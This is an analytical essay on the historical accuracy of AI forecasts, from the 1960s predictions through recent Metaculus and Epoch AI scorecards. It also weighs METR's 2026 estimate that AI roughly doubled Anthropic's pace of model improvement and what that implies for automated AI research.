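7. What would remain out of reach with a thousand times the computing? The Logic Theorist's methods could never have proved theorem \*2.13, however long it ran.

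## What the record says about forecasts of automated research

OpenAI has set March 2028 as its date for an automated AI researcher, and some forecasters expect something similar sooner. Skeptics of such dates often cite the history of AI, and proponents often reply that this history no longer applies. Judging either view requires the track record of AI forecasts, which is longer and more varied than the seven claims.

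### The early forecasts

In 2016 Muehlhauser traced many old predictions of human-level AI back to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy. He found that there was real optimism between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article is unreliable in other ways. Its writer called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

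Herbert Simon forecast in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", and he was wrong. This forecast also looks milder in context, because he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving machines and in some kinds of problem solving. But that exception was about which jobs would be economical to automate, not what machines would be able to do.

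Other optimists meant what they wrote. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if it came within a century. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date back 16 years, to about 1994, give or take ten years. Good also expected such a machine to design a better one, starting an "explosion" of progress. People care about automated AI research today because of the same idea.

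The best evidence of what the wider field thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. The question was when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

| Answer | Share | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | None |

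Few people would say that any computer met the description in 1992 or 2022, so the largest group was right. Because 59% chose a date no later than 2022, the typical respondent was too optimistic, but much less so than the famous quotations suggest. Nobody seems to have asked the 67 respondents how confident they were, so we can't tell whether they were well calibrated.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of predictions that give a date in 2012. They worked from 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and the experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. This suggests that many of them chose a comfortable distance instead of working from evidence.

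Muehlhauser doubted that such a collection represents the field. He sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of it and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who talk to each other tend to agree, so the clustering may reflect the views of those circles more than the views of AI researchers.

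### What seven cases can settle

The seven claims can't fill the gap. Suppose that one of them counts as a success, meaning that its method went on to do the kind of work its makers had claimed. Genetic programming is the natural choice because AlphaEvolve uses its loop. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case succeeds from s successes in n cases:

(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (1 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 22%

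The rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the cases, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. On that assumption, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 3% and 53%. So the seven cases give no strong reason to reject either the view that one such claim in twenty succeeds or the view that half do.

The count of one is also open to dispute. It could be zero by a strict standard, because chip designers never adopted John Koza's circuits, or two by a generous standard that includes BACON, because scientists do use equation search.

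| Successes out of seven | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.3% to 37% |
| 1 | 22% | 3% to 53% |
| 2 | 33% | 9% to 65% |

Estimating a rate near 22% to within ten points either way would take about 65 randomly drawn cases. Famous cases are a poor substitute because they can leave out successes as well as failures, since a program that works without incident stops getting coverage. The calculation also estimates only how likely a claim is to come true, while the accuracy of a forecast of automated research depends on when it does.

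### Forecasts since 2019

Forecasters have left a much better record since 2019 because they gave probabilities in answer to questions written in advance. That year, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

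For most questions, the forecasters spread their probability over a range of numerical values. Prieto checked where the true value fell within each spread. If forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of the true values land in each tenth of the probability. Across all the questions he found no bias in either direction, because two errors cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.

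Prieto was cautious about the second error, since some of the questions had little to do with AI progress, such as those about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The forecasts were also not very good. On the score he used, a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. This tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions of that type, and about 30% of its forecasts scored below zero.

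Some forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks were far too low. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave 2.3%, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. On that question the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

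Those participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. Prieto also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak signs of the opposite bias in AI forecasts, towards expecting progress too soon.

In surveys, AI researchers have moved their forecasts of full automation earlier, as one would expect if they had been underestimating the pace of progress. The group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. In 2016 they also predicted that their own job would not be automated for more than 80 years.

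Epoch AI published a fuller scorecard of forecasts that 421 people made about 2025. The organisers recruited most of them through X and an AI newsletter. Half expected that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
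| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
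| Will OpenAI raise its risk rating for cybersecurity? | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Will it raise the one for biological and similar weapons? | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Will it raise the one for model autonomy? | Low | 65% | Yes |

The benchmark forecasts were impressive, especially since scores were rising fast. Comparing them with the starting values makes them look slightly better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified when some people answered. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even from people who expected enormous changes within five years. The Brier score for the three ratings is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3, or 0.26, which is no better than answering 50% each time.

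METR built RE-Bench to measure the automation of AI research, so it is the most relevant test here. By the end of 2025 a model had beaten the human experts' baseline on the five of its seven tasks that counted towards the result. Epoch AI points out that the tasks are clean, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. Passing the test on schedule therefore did not show that AI could do real research. In the survey, people who expected machines to overtake human workers by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected it later, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who is right about the next ten.

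### One company's measured speed-up

Until 2026, most statements about how much AI was speeding up AI research were forecasts or impressions. From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

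Most of the public evidence is one index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version that includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR allowed for more error in its overall judgement and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

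*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making recent growth look too fast, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

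METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back. But METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training.

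Anthropic's redactions matter more for the 80% than for the 1.9. They cover intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Outsiders can roughly check the index against public benchmark scores, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, because Anthropic removed them. METR took no payment for the work, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

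Anthropic's speedup could also be explained without automated research. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index also began to rise twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI started to train models by trial and error to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same kind of training a year later.

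The objection is good, and it fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, whose earlier trend already includes OpenAI's jump. METR partly agrees, since it thinks non-AI factors contributed in late 2025. The next year should help settle the matter, because the rate of progress should rise again if better AI keeps making researchers faster, but stay flat or fall if the gain was a one-off from a training method. But a flat rate would not quite rule out a large role for AI, because ideas get harder to find and researchers may need more help just to keep the same pace.

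### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the company's three filings. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the third filing, it declared the threshold met based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

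The threshold applies when a year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Under the policy, Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling, so the announcement is at least partly a forecast, although it is easy to read as a claim about something that has already happened. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

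There is good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved still leaned towards "not crossed". The uncertainty was at least 0.5 either way, too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

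### How much faster are the researchers?

Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by more than its models did, but estimates of how much more vary widely. The simplest evidence is what staff say. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found the staff survey in it weak because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's 2025 trial also gives reason to doubt self-reports, since experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

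Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them gave a researcher speed-up of more than two times. This result holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and machine-written code may well be wordier. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

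Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. She works at METR but took no part in its report and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress in AI comes from better software and from more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of the old pace, so that ½ + ½ = 1. If compute grows as before and the total doubles, software has to supply 1½, three times as much as it did. If software had supplied two thirds of the old pace, it would need to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses two to three.
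2. Finding better software takes researchers' labour and also computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes with √(labour × experiments). With no extra computing for experiments, three times the progress needs nine times the labour, and twice the progress needs four times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. She therefore raises her range of four to nine to about ten.

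Ten times the labour is equivalent to every researcher having ten days to work in each calendar day. Having ten times the staff would produce less, since large teams work less efficiently. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times the labour.

The squaring in step 2 makes the answer very sensitive to the starting figure. If the pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same arithmetic gives software 1.8 times as fast and labour only about three times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold speed-up from Mythos, an Anthropic model, very unlikely, though its author says he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe it.

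Several people have since used the measurements to forecast dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz thinks METR's doubling came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Forecasters close to the subject had again expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

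### Discount every date

Some people treat the old record as a reason to expect every forecast date to slip. Muehlhauser came across this view often enough to investigate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that people overestimate how quickly new technology arrives, and every January he scores the dated predictions he made in 2018. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2021 that AI researchers keep mistaking success on a narrow task for the first step towards general intelligence.

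The best argument for discounting today's forecasts is that the earlier forecasters were also experts with working systems. Simon and Newell had a program that proved theorems, and the engineers of Japan's Fifth Generation built working machines, but their forecasts came true 25 to 30 years late and by methods other than theirs. Today's figures also come from companies with a lot to gain from being believed, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when it filed its statements.

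A few old cases cannot tell us how much to discount forecasts of automated research. The chess forecast was for ten years but took 40 to come true, a factor of four. Applying that factor to the 18 months between OpenAI's September 2026 statement and its March 2028 goal gives late 2032, still within six years of the statement. Adding the 30 years by which the chess forecast was late gives 2058 instead. Anyone who discounts these forecasts also has to explain why forecasters have so often underestimated progress since 2021.

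Someone who holds this view should change their mind if an outside group measures the same acceleration on messy, long-running work that no program can grade, or if OpenAI meets its 2028 goal under a definition that someone else set beforehand. If the deadline passes and people still run the research, the case for this view gets stronger.

### Trust the measured trend

Cotra, Todd and Mowshowitz give the old forecasts almost no weight. They would say that Simon and Newell had no series of measurements to extend, while today's forecasters have scores for hundreds of models over several years. The bullish group's forecasts in Epoch AI's survey were close on most benchmarks, and Cotra finished third of the 421 participants. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also cites revenue, which doesn't depend on benchmarks. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies,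 excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eight times a year when he wrote.

Measured trends are a much better basis for forecasts than intuition, but forecasters have extended them before. In 1988, Hans Moravec projected that supercomputers would match the human brain's computing power by 2010. Computers did become about as fast as he expected, but the supercomputers of 2010 could not do a person's work, because speed was not the only thing missing. Koza also had a table of rising results when he forecast more of them. Forecasters can mistake a trend in one quantity for a trend in another. A benchmark index measures tasks with clear answers, while the forecasts concern the whole job of research. The fast stretch that METR measured is also only a year long.

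A fall in the index's growth to its old rate over several generations of models would count against this view. But companies may slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026, so slower growth might reflect a decision rather than a technical limit. Nobody had a similar reason to hold back chess programs. Continued rapid gains on the index with little change in ungraded research would also count against the view.

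### Look for particular obstacles

The reasoning in old forecasts can also be useful without the dates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 RAND report, and many researchers dismissed him. Muehlhauser expected to side with them, but after reading the report he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had said something similar in 1961. He thought that pattern recognition and judgement might need a machine in which no single part has a simple function and groups of parts work together, which is a fair description of a neural network.

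Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons in this way about the present. He breaks the feedback loop into three links:

- Better AI supplies more research labour.
- More labour produces more total research effort, unless a shortage of computing for experiments gets in the way.
- More effort produces better AI.

METR's findings made him much more confident in the link from better AI to labour, and he now expects full automation of AI research sooner. He changed his mind much less about whether computing power will become a limit. He says a doubling without such a limit rules out the strictest versions of the view that it will, but the limit could still appear later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, which extra labour can't replace.

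Under Cotra's rule, software progress rises with the square root of research labour, so going from three times the old rate of progress to six would require labour to rise from nine times its old level to 36 times. If experiments are more of a bottleneck than the rule assumes, even that would not be enough. Davidson should worry less about this bottleneck if progress keeps accelerating while computing for experiments grows no faster than before, and more if researchers speed up but the models do not improve any faster.

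This approach makes the best use of the old cases because it involves checking whether the causes of past failures are still present. Language models have largely removed one cause, the lack of broad knowledge, but much research still has no reliable way to check results, and METR's measurement covers only work whose results can be checked reliably. However, a list of obstacles doesn't show how long each will last, and a determined sceptic can always add another. A reader convinced by Dreyfus in 1965 would have been right to doubt the ten-year forecasts but could not have known when a different method would succeed.
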